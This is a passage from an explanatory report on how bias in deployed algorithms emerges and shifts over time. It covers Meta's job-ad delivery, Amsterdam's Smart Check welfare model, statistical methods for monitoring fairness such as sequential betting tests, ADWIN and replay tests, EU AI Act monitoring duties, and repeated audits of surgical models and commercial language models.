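This gap can appear even if the training data is unbiased and men and women click on the same things. It is more useful to call it a market effect than interaction bias, because better training data would not remove it. The term "interaction bias" could be stretched to cover advertisers' bids, since advertisers are also users of the platform, but the algorithm doesn't have to learn anything for the gap to appear, and the gap could change overnight if a large cosmetics company stopped advertising. To remove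 it, the platform would have to change its delivery rule, for example by setting aside part of the budget for each group.

Price cannot explain what the campaign group Global Witness found on Facebook. In 2022 and 2023, it paid to run adverts for real jobs in the Netherlands and five other countries. Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview from October 2026 with a lawyer for the Dutch complainants, describes the pictures and wording as gender-neutral. The results appear in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs that men typically hold, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs that women typically hold, such as preschool teacher. If equal numbers of men and women were available to see the adverts,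 the impact ratios were

9.1 / 90.9 = 0.10 for women and 21.4 / 78.6 = 0.27 for men.

Facebook's algorithm was probably predicting that men and women would be interested in different work, because whether men or women saw more of an advert depended on the job. If the only cause had been that women were more expensive to reach, men would have seen more of both kinds of advert.

Those predictions could have come from old records, from users' clicks or from both. MediaLaws notes that the algorithm learns from clicks, which can reinforce stereotypes, as in the earlier job board example. But without measurements from before the algorithm learned from those clicks, the percentages cannot show that the gap grew.

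Two European regulators nevertheless found discrimination. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated indirectly by gender, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice had disproportionately affected one gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, Global Witness's research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and had not shown that it was doing so. In October 2025, the French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

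The Dutch institute put the burden of proof on Meta, so it could find discrimination without establishing how the algorithm had acquired its stereotypes. That makes sense for a regulator, since a job seeker who never sees a vacancy loses the same opportunity whatever the cause. However, the finding doesn't establish whether the cause was training-data bias or interaction bias.

A scheduled audit could have found these gaps if it measured who saw the adverts. Meta does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, so an auditor who checked only the advertisers' settings would have found nothing wrong. Finding the cause would require Meta's help. The company could deliver the same advert without the price difference, then with an algorithm that had not learned from recent clicks, and compare the audiences.

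### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for further investigation, and measured it for bias before and during live use. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a mistaken flag can cause distress. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

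According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model flagged 43.9% of applicants without Dutch nationality who did not need investigating, compared with 25.9% of such applicants with Dutch nationality. Among the applicants it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch did not need investigating. The model was therefore unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and to Dutch applicants by the second. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict between measures.

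The city chose a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. This was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. An auditor can calculate this measure without knowing whether the people the model did not flag should have been investigated.

To correct the gap, the city adjusted the training data, giving less weight to past non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more weight to those who had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. It then used the adjusted model on real applications in a 2023 pilot. The table shows which applicants the model wrongly flagged more often at each stage. The results come from Lighthouse Reports and from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), produced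 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

| Groups compared | Original model | After adjustment | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Men and women | Men, by 14% | Little change | Women, by 22% |
| Parents and others | Parents | Parents, by a larger margin | Parents |

The original gap was training-data bias, although the model's pattern was the opposite of the caseworkers', who had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. One possible explanation is that caseworkers had sent many Dutch applicants for investigation on weak grounds. The records would then contain many Dutch applicants with nothing wrong, and a model trained on them would learn to rate similar applicants as lower risk.

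The reversal in the pilot is harder to explain. Neither the city nor the journalists describe any retraining during the pilot, so the model probably did not learn the new bias from use. The adjustment could have overcorrected for nationality, but the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not tried to correct it.

A change in the applicants could explain both reversals. The city had tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed in their assets, housing or previous claims. The way people used the system had also changed, since investigators' findings had no consequences for applicants in the earlier tests but did in the pilot. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so investigators may have judged similar applications differently once their findings affected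 applicants.

Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a difference of 22%. The gap of 2.2 points would have a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 800 + 0.122 × 0.878 / 800) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points,

and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the figure would be about 3%. The pilot was therefore large enough to raise a concern but perhaps too small to settle it.

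This may be why the city's conclusion was more cautious than the journalists'. The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the final bias analysis as inconclusive. It also reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better at finding applications that needed one. Its analysis was also limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city ran the journalists' tests itself and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

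A replay test could narrow down the causes. The city could run the original and adjusted models on both sets of applications and have the same investigators judge the flagged cases without knowing which model chose them. If the adjusted model wrongly flagged more women only among the 2023 applications, a change in the applicants would be the likely cause. If the reversal disappeared when the cases were judged again, the earlier investigators' decisions would be a better explanation.

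City staff noticed the problem within months because they had planned to check for bias during the pilot, and the alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023. The model would have passed an audit before release on the measure the city cared about most. Even the pilot's bias analysis missed the gap for parents, because the city did not examine whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing results by nationality could still leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

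Public records can also lag behind the evidence. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It lists Smart Check as out of use but still gives the favourable results from before the pilot.

### Which failures become public

Many other cases would not come to light the way these did. Anyone on Twitter could read Tay's posts, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. Global Witness had to buy adverts to expose the gap on Facebook, and the Amsterdam investigation depended on an unusually open city government. Lighthouse Reports had also investigated a welfare model in Rotterdam. Officials there had never tested whether it disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. If either model had gradually become less fair, its owner would have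 had no measurements to show it.

Collections of incidents probably overstate the share of failures that are sudden. Suppose 100 systems become biased, 10 within days and 90 over several years. If journalists report 8 of the sudden failures and 4 of the slow ones, two thirds of the published cases will be sudden, compared with a tenth of all failures. A policing feedback loop that takes years to produce a noticeable change could easily go unreported.

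Case reports also lack the comparison groups that made the memory experiments informative. Microsoft offered XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China, as a partial comparison for Tay. Santa Clara University notes that some journalists called XiaoIce "nicer" or "kinder". But the two chatbots operated in different languages and countries, so the comparison cannot show whether the difference came from Tay's users, its design or something else.

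According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If it had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have checked whether they also wrongly flagged more women that summer. A similar gap in both halves would have pointed to the applicants or the investigators, and a gap only in the model's half would have pointed to Smart Check.

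## Methods for monitoring a live system

Amsterdam's staff had planned to measure Smart Check's errors during the pilot, so they noticed that the errors had shifted, but they could not establish the cause. An owner who wants to both detect and explain such a shift has to decide before release what the system will record, because most of the evidence is impossible to reconstruct later.

### What to record and who responds

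Monitoring starts with a log, a file where the software adds an entry for every decision. Calculating selection rates requires only the decision and the person's group from each entry. The other information in an entry helps explain changes in the rates.

| What the log records | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The input, exactly as the system received it | Replay tests |
| The output, with any score and cut-off | Selection rates, and noticing that somebody moved the cut-off |
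| The model version, instructions and settings | Checking whether an update coincided with a change in the gap |
| The contents of any long-term memory | Repeating an answer with and without the user's history |
| The decision a person finally made | Separating the system's bias from its users' bias |
| The later outcome | Error rates and calibration |
| The person's group, or an estimate of it | Every comparison between groups |

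A chatbot's memory is easy to overlook because it keeps changing. If the log records only a manager's question and the chatbot's answer, an auditor who repeats the question a month later will get an answer based on different memories.

Even logged outcomes need careful interpretation, because acting on a warning can change the outcome. If a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents a suicide attempt, the log shows a warning with no attempt after it, which looks like a false positive. If doctors act on warnings more often for one group, the system will seem less accurate for that group.

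Owners who lack group data, a common problem in hiring, may estimate it, for example from names, but errors in these estimates shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a system selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the groups are equally large, and the estimate is wrong for 10% of each. The people recorded as men then include some women, and vice versa, so the measured rates are 49% and 41%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10.

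It makes sense to track the gap in selection rates first, because it is available immediately, while error rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known. The system's owner should also count how many people from each group use the system, since a badly served group may leave. For a chatbot with memory, the owner should calculate the gap for each user as well as the average.

An alarm achieves little unless somebody has the authority to act on it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that hospitals lack guidance on when a loss of fairness should make them pause a tool. The licence for a purchased model may also forbid the hospital to retrain or recalibrate it, so the hospital can only stop using the tool or wait for the vendor's next version. Before release, the owner can decide who investigates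 an alarm, who can pause the system and how large a gap requires a pause. Complaints should go to the same people because, as Davis and colleagues note, users may notice that a tool is failing before the statistics show it.

### How long a gap takes to detect

Suppose a hiring system selects half of all men and half of all women at release, and the rate for women then falls to 40%. The auditor compares the two groups with an ordinary test at 5% significance, meaning that a fair system would cause an alarm 5% of the time. She also wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of people she needs in each group is about

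n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40%, this gives

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

If women's rate falls only to 45%, detecting the gap requires about 1,560 people per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. With 100 people a month in the smaller group, that takes 16 months, compared with 4 months for the larger gap.

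The smaller gap also harms more women before the auditor is likely to find it. With a five-point fall, about 78 of 1,560 women lose their places, compared with about 39 of 385 with a ten-point fall.

These figures depend heavily on the relative size of the groups and how accurately the auditor can identify each person's group. If men greatly outnumber women, the men's rate is known almost exactly, and the auditor needs only about 190 women to detect the ten-point gap. If she has to estimate each person's group and gets 10% wrong, the gap looks like eight points and she needs about 600 people per group. Small hospitals also have trouble getting enough data to audit clinical tools, and Davis and colleagues suggest that they could pool their data.

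A longer period includes more people but mixes old results with new ones. If the gap between two groups grows steadily from zero to ten percentage points over a year, the year's average is only five points. The last month's gap is close to ten, but with 100 people per group its standard error is seven points, so that month alone is weak evidence of a gap.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Testing more often does not solve this problem and creates another. If a fair system has a 95% chance of passing each monthly test, its chance of passing twelve independent tests is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is therefore

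1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Testing twelve independent gaps in one month carries the same chance of at least one false alarm as testing one gap on new data every month for a year, so the auditor should choose a few important gaps in advance. If each monthly test uses all the data collected so far instead of only the new data, the chance of a false alarm during the year is lower, at roughly 20%, but it keeps rising for as long as the tests continue.

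The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the twelve tests, so that each uses a significance level of about 0.4%. To keep the same power against the ten-point gap, each test then needs about 670 people per group instead of 385. The auditor also has to know in advance how many tests there will be. If the system has no planned end date, she can halve the level each time, using 2.5% for the first test and 1.25% for the second. By the twelfth test, however, the level is about 0.001%, and only a very large gap would cause an alarm.

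### Betting against fairness

Sequential testing avoids the problem by using a rule that allows for repeated looks from the start. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe their version as a series of bets by somebody who doubts that a system is fair. She starts with a stake of 1. In each round she learns whether the system selected one man and one woman, and her stake is multiplied by

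1 + λ(m − w).

Here m is 1 if the system selected the man and 0 if it did not, and w is defined the same way for the woman. She chooses λ before seeing the results. A positive λ is a bet that the system favours men, and a larger λ risks more of the stake.

If λ is 0.2, the auditor's stake grows by 20% when the system selects only the man, shrinks by 20% when it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the system selects men and women at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so her expected stake stays at 1. She raises an alarm if her stake reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, her chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, over the system's whole life, even if she checks after every decision.

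Now suppose the system selects 50% of men and 40% of women. It selects only the man in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of rounds and only the woman in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.30 × ln 1.2 + 0.20 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0101 per round.

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm goes off after about 300 rounds on average, or three months if 100 women apply each month. For a five-point gap, with the best λ for that gap, it takes about 1,200 rounds. These figures are optimistic because they assume she knew the best λ from the start. In the published method, λ starts at 0 and adjusts to the results so far, so the alarm takes longer.

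Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Conventional tests without a correction sometimes detected unfairness sooner, but they also raised very many false alarms. Tests with the halving correction were usually slower than betting. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, betting again detected the change faster than the corrected tests.

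The basic bet is against a gap of zero, so it would eventually raise an alarm about any training-data bias, even if nothing had changed since release. To detect growth in the gap, the auditor can set a tolerance equal to the gap at release. She splits her stake in half, bets one half that the system favours men by more than the tolerance and the other half that it favours women by more than the tolerance, and raises an alarm when either half has grown fortyfold. A tolerance slows detection considerably, and with one of five points, the ten-point gap takes almost five times as long to detect as with none.

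The method is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and then closes, although in practice it will if the gap lasts long enough. It also cannot show that a system is fair, because the stake may have failed to grow only because there was too little data.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can end in a finding of either compliance or violation. After each result, the test compares the best-fitting pair of selection rates with a gap inside the tolerance to the best-fitting pair with a gap outside it. It stops when one pair fits the data much better than the other or when the auditor runs out of queries. For example, if the tolerance is five points and the system has selected 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, the measured gap is ten points, twice the tolerance. But rates of 50% and 40% fit the data only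 about 1.7 times as well as rates of roughly 47.5% and 42.5%, which are just within the tolerance, so the auditor has to continue.

In the paper's experiments, the test often reached no decision within a realistic number of queries when a model's gap was near the tolerance. Tests of equal opportunity needed considerably more data than tests of selection rates, because they use only people who deserved the favourable result. Access to the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries, but helped little when the gap was near the tolerance. The stopping thresholds are working rules with no exact guarantee on false alarms, so the betting method is safer if a false accusation would do serious harm.

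### Detectors with adaptive windows

An auditor may also want an up-to-date estimate of the gap, which requires choosing how much old data to include. A drift detector with an adaptive window makes this choice automatically, based on the data. ADWIN, a widely used example, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, it discards the older part and reports a change. The window therefore grows while the system is stable, making the estimate more precise, and shrinks after a change so that old results don't dilute the new ones.

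In the detector's simplest form, if each part contains N yes-or-no results, the averages have to differ by at least

√( ln(8N/δ) / N ),

where δ sets how readily it raises false alarms. With δ at 0.05 and 400 women in each part, the threshold is about 17 percentage points, so the detector would not react to a fall from 50% to 40%. It would need about 1,220 women before the fall and as many after it, which at 100 a month means waiting a year. The threshold is high because the detector tests so many possible splits. This suits a website with thousands of decisions an hour much better than an employer.

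A detector should track the gap between men's and women's selection rates, because one that tracked only women's rate would also react if the employer began hiring fewer people of both sexes. The measurements from release should also stay available as a fixed point of comparison. Once the detector has discarded the results from before the gap widened, the wider gap becomes its baseline, and an auditor who consulted only the detector would see a stable system. Comparing each month with the month before can also miss gradual change. The job board's rate for women fell from 27% to 21% in a year, which is half a point a month and too little to notice in any single comparison.

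### Finding the cause with a replay test

A monitoring system can raise an alarm because a model is being used on a different population, even if the model has not become worse. Davis and colleagues examined a program at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that warns doctors about patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. During its first year, doctors had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped, and in a typical month afterwards it was 136, because the hospital had begun using the program on a much broader population. Among the original kinds of patients, the number was only 22. Retraining the model to repair a decline would have been a mistake, although the hospital still had to decide whether the program was worth using on the new patients.

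Davis and colleagues could find the cause by separating the old population from the new one. A replay test is more general. Suppose a hiring system's impact ratio falls from 0.90 at launch to 0.76 a year later. The auditor runs the launch model on today's applicants and gets 0.88. The applicants alone therefore account for

0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02

of the fall, and changes to the system account for

0.88 − 0.76 = 0.12.

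She could equally have run today's system on the launch applicants. Suppose that gives 0.80.

| | Launch applicants | Today's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Launch system | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Today's system | 0.80 | 0.76 |

By this route, changes to the system account for 0.10 of the fall and changes in the applicants for 0.04. Both answers are correct. The order matters when the two causes reinforce each other. For example, today's system may have learned to mark down part-time work, and more of today's women may have worked part-time. The new rule then does more harm among today's applicants than it would have among the earlier ones. The auditor can report both results or average them, which gives 0.11 for the system and 0.03 for the applicants. If she runs only one replay, running the launch model on today's applicants is usually more useful, because it estimates how the changes affect people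 now.

Some of the 0.12 fall may come from changes the provider made for reasons unrelated to the system's users. To isolate interaction bias, the auditor asks the provider to rebuild today's system with the same updates but without the records of its use, and with an empty memory. If this version has an impact ratio of 0.85 on today's applicants, the provider's updates account for 0.03 of the fall and user-derived data for 0.09.

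With 1,000 men and 1,000 women at each date, and half of the men selected, the 0.02 attributed to applicants has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true figure could easily be zero. The 0.12 is less affected by chance because both systems judged the same people. A replay is possible only if the owner has kept the launch model, its instructions and its cut-off. If a company rents its model from a provider, the old version may no longer be available.

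### Holding out a random group

Some of the change in applicants may itself result from interaction bias. If the job board rarely shows engineering vacancies to women, experienced women may stop using it. A replay test would attribute the resulting gap to the change in applicants, even though the system caused that change.

A holdout group can show how much of the growth in a system's bias comes from learning from its users. The owner randomly assigns some users to a copy of the system that does not learn from use and keeps them there for months. Suppose a job board showed a vacancy to 30% of men and 27% of women at release, and to 30% and 21% a year later. If the figures in the holdout group after that year are 30% and 26%, the gap grew by one percentage point without learning and by six with it, so learning caused five points of the growth. The owner should also compare how many women in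 each group have stopped using the board.

The studies with live users that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed have a similar design. One group gets recommendations from a system with a remedy for bias, and a control group gets them from a system without it. A holdout for interaction bias has to run long enough for feedback to build up. The two copies of the system must not share data, because a holdout copy that retrains on everybody's clicks will acquire the same bias. For a hiring assistant with long-term memory, the owner should randomly assign managers, not applicants, because the memory belongs to the manager.

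Detecting a difference with a small holdout group takes a long time. Suppose 100 women a month apply through a hiring system and 5% of them go to the holdout copy. Detecting a ten-point difference between women's selection rates in the two copies requires about 206 women in the holdout group, which takes almost three and a half years. If half of the women go to each copy, it takes about eight months.

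Random assignment is ethically difficult because the owner knowingly treats similar people differently, and one group gets the worse system. This is easy to accept for film recommendations and much harder for welfare or medical care. Withholding a remedy for a known bias from a control group raises the same objection. Random assignment is most defensible when nobody yet knows which version is fairer, as would have been true if Amsterdam had compared Smart Check with its caseworkers. Once the answer is clear, that justification no longer holds, so the owner should monitor the comparison with a sequential test and end the holdout when the test detects a difference. An independent review beforehand and a way for people to appeal would also reduce the harm, but people in the worse group would still bear some of it.

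### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare. Article 10, which mainly concerns training-data bias, sets quality criteria for the data used to train and test these systems and requires providers to look for and correct harmful biases.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "the risk of possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. It is less clear whether this covers a chatbot whose parameters stay fixed while its memory grows. The provision seems not to cover a system that never changes but makes its users more biased, like the network in the faces experiment, although the same article more generally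 requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. A provider could therefore keep logs that satisfy a careless reading of the law but lack the memory state or model version that a replay test needs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers* describes the provider's duty to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which is called post-market monitoring. However, the employer or agency that uses the system may hold much of this data.

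The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. It also allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a includes a reference to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Organisations that use high-risk systems may process sensitive data for this purpose, but the amendment does not require them to look for bias.

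The conditions could make long-run monitoring harder. An organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not let other parties access it. The organisation could keep monthly totals for each group, but a replay test that compares groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. An outside auditor may have to send calculations for the organisation to run instead of receiving the records.

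According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The start date for post-market monitoring is less certain. The amendment postpones the sections that contain Articles 10, 12 and 15, but not Article 72, which sets out the monitoring duty in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the duty as having applied to some regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and it is hard to see how a provider could owe the duty before those rules apply. The Commission's timeline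 gives no earlier date for the monitoring duty.

The rules apply to a system already in use when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Gradual learning from users may not count as a design change. If it doesn't, a private company's hiring system released before December 2027 could develop interaction bias for years without being subject to the Act's provision on feedback loops.

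## Systems measured repeatedly over months and years

Two research projects have measured fairness repeatedly over long periods. One kept its models fixed for ten years while the patients changed, and the other asked commercial models the same questions for 13 months while the providers changed those models.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used the records of 1,739,666 operations at American veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The models did not take race as an input. They then ran the models on later operations, up to September 2023, and measured the errors for each quarter. They compared women with men, and they compared only Black and White patients by race because other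 racial groups were too small.

The table shows the gaps in the 2013 test data, in percentage points. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Gap at the start | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 (11.2 to 13.7) | +9.6 (8.0 to 11.3) | +9.0 (7.8 to 10.2) |
| True positive rate, women minus men | +8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |
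| Accuracy, Black minus White | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | +1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) |
| True positive rate, Black minus White | +5.4 (−5.1 to 15.6) | +2.0 (−2.4 to 6.1) | +3.4 (−5.2 to 11.4) |

The models were more accurate for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of the women who were later readmitted or developed pneumonia. This was probably because women had fewer complications, so the models flagged fewer of them and raised fewer false alarms. When an outcome is rare, accuracy depends mostly on false alarms. For example, only about 1% of patients died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would be about 99% accurate but would miss every death.

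The intervals for women are wide because the test data included only about 2,600 women, of whom probably fewer than 30 died. The later quarters had a similar problem, since about 3,700 women had operations in an average quarter and probably fewer than 40 died. If a model correctly flags 80% of 37 deaths, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The study's evidence of drift therefore comes mainly from accuracy, false alarms and calibration, which use every patient.

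Over the decade, accuracy fell in all three models and the accuracy gap between women and men widened. The models were more accurate for women at the start, so men fell further behind. The accuracy gap by race widened only in the pneumonia model, where accuracy fell for both groups but faster for Black patients. That model had started out slightly more accurate for Black patients, so the gap presumably closed before it opened in the other direction, and an audit around that time would have found almost no difference.

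Interaction bias cannot explain this drift, because Davis and colleagues ran the models on old records and no doctor saw the predictions. Meanwhile, women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, and the pandemic disrupted outcomes in 2020. The researchers did not measure how much each of these changes contributed to the drift, but their results show that gaps can widen steadily even when no users react to the predictions.

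### Updates fitted mostly to men

The researchers also ran a second copy of each model and updated it whenever a drift detector found that its calibration had worsened for patients as a whole. Most such updates keep the trained model and adjust its output probabilities. Over the decade, the death model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

The updates had varying effects on the accuracy gap between women and men. In the readmission model, they brought the gap back to roughly its starting size. In the death model, they slowed its growth. In the pneumonia model, they made no detectable difference, although the paper's discussion section describes some improvement. The updates also did not close the racial gap that had opened in the pneumonia model, even though accuracy improved for both Black and White patients.

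In the pneumonia model without updates, calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, who had started with slightly worse calibration, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. The updates improved calibration more for men than for women, leaving a larger gap than in the model without updates. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the model without updates, although it was no better calibrated for either sex.

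A likely reason is that about 91% of the patients were men. Suppose a model has come to overstate the risk by 2 points for men and 1 point for women. The average error is

0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 ≈ 1.9 points.

Subtracting 1.9 points from every prediction makes the men's predictions almost exact but leaves the women's 0.9 points too low, which is hardly better than before. If both sexes' predictions had been 2 points too high, the same kind of update would have corrected both.

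Updating can also involve a trade-off within the whole population. The original readmission model had gradually become better at identifying patients who would return to hospital. The updates restored its accuracy but lowered its true positive rate below the starting level, so it missed more of those patients.

It can be hard to measure how much an update has changed a gap between groups. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example in which the original model has a true positive rate of 50% for both groups, and the update raises one group's rate to 55%, creating a five-point gap. If the auditor tests 2,000 people from the first group and 500 from the second, she will on average find an increase of only three points. The original model will appear to have a gap of about two points, because she counts the size of chance differences and ignores their direction.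 Averaging the results of ten such audits does not remove the error.

Even large audits may not show whether updating a system changed a gap. In one experiment, Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 people per period over ten periods, to test whether updating had changed a gap by more than half a percentage point. With one common method of calculating confidence intervals, only 81 audits reached a conclusion, and 3 of those were wrong. With another method, 419 reached a conclusion, but 43 were wrong, including 13 that falsely reported a smaller gap.

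### A venture-funding audit repeated over 13 months

Unlike a hospital that trains its own model, a company that rents a language model does not decide when it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit of a rented model remains accurate by asking models to act as venture capitalists. Each model read a short pitch, decided whether to invest and, if so, named an amount in euros.

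The main pitch described an AI tool for learning languages. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied. Each of the 36 names suggested a gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious but in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining the names and universities gave 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and added five more pitches in the last round, for a total of 248,400 calls.

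The main measure was Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the amounts. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, and the standard deviation was about €36,000, so

d = 16,950 / 36,000 ≈ 0.47.

The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the main pitch, with effect sizes from 0.17 to 0.88 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). In October 2026, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

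Only one of the four models from 2025 was still available in the same way a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service used in the audit. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still offered under the same dated version name. With identical prompts, its elite advantage had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over White American names had disappeared.

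The evidence for a change in GPT-4.1 is good overall but weak for any one effect. A joint test of nine effects showed a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). But no single effect had changed significantly once Facchini corrected for testing nine effects and allowed for the small number of names. The 5,400 answers come from only 36 names, so although they make each average precise, they are not 5,400 independent pieces of evidence about founders. A repeat after five weeks gave an elite advantage of 0.38, so the model was fairly stable over that shorter period.

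### The size of the effect in successor models

Three of the providers had replaced their original model, and OpenAI offered a newer model alongside GPT-4.1. The table compares the elite advantage in each original model and its successor. The original models' figures are from 2025, except GPT-4.1's, which are from the same day in 2026 as its successor's.

| Original and successor | Cohen's d | Average advantage in euros |
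|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The two measures often disagree. Mistral's d more than doubled although the advantage in euros fell, because the amounts had become much less spread out. Their standard deviation dropped from about €106,000 to €39,000, and

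24,084 / 106,000 ≈ 0.23, while 19,691 / 39,000 ≈ 0.51.

An auditor who chose between the measures after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a deterioration.

The advantage DeepSeek gave founders from elite universities also shifted from how much they received toward whether they were funded. The old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the new model 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the difference in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. A yearly audit that looked only at these amounts would have recorded a large improvement.

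The overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs, but only DeepSeek's change in the elite advantage remained significant after the strictest correction. Three of the comparisons were also made a year apart, so the effect of changing the model can't be separated from the effect of time. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in only five weeks, under the same model name. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so it is unclear whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

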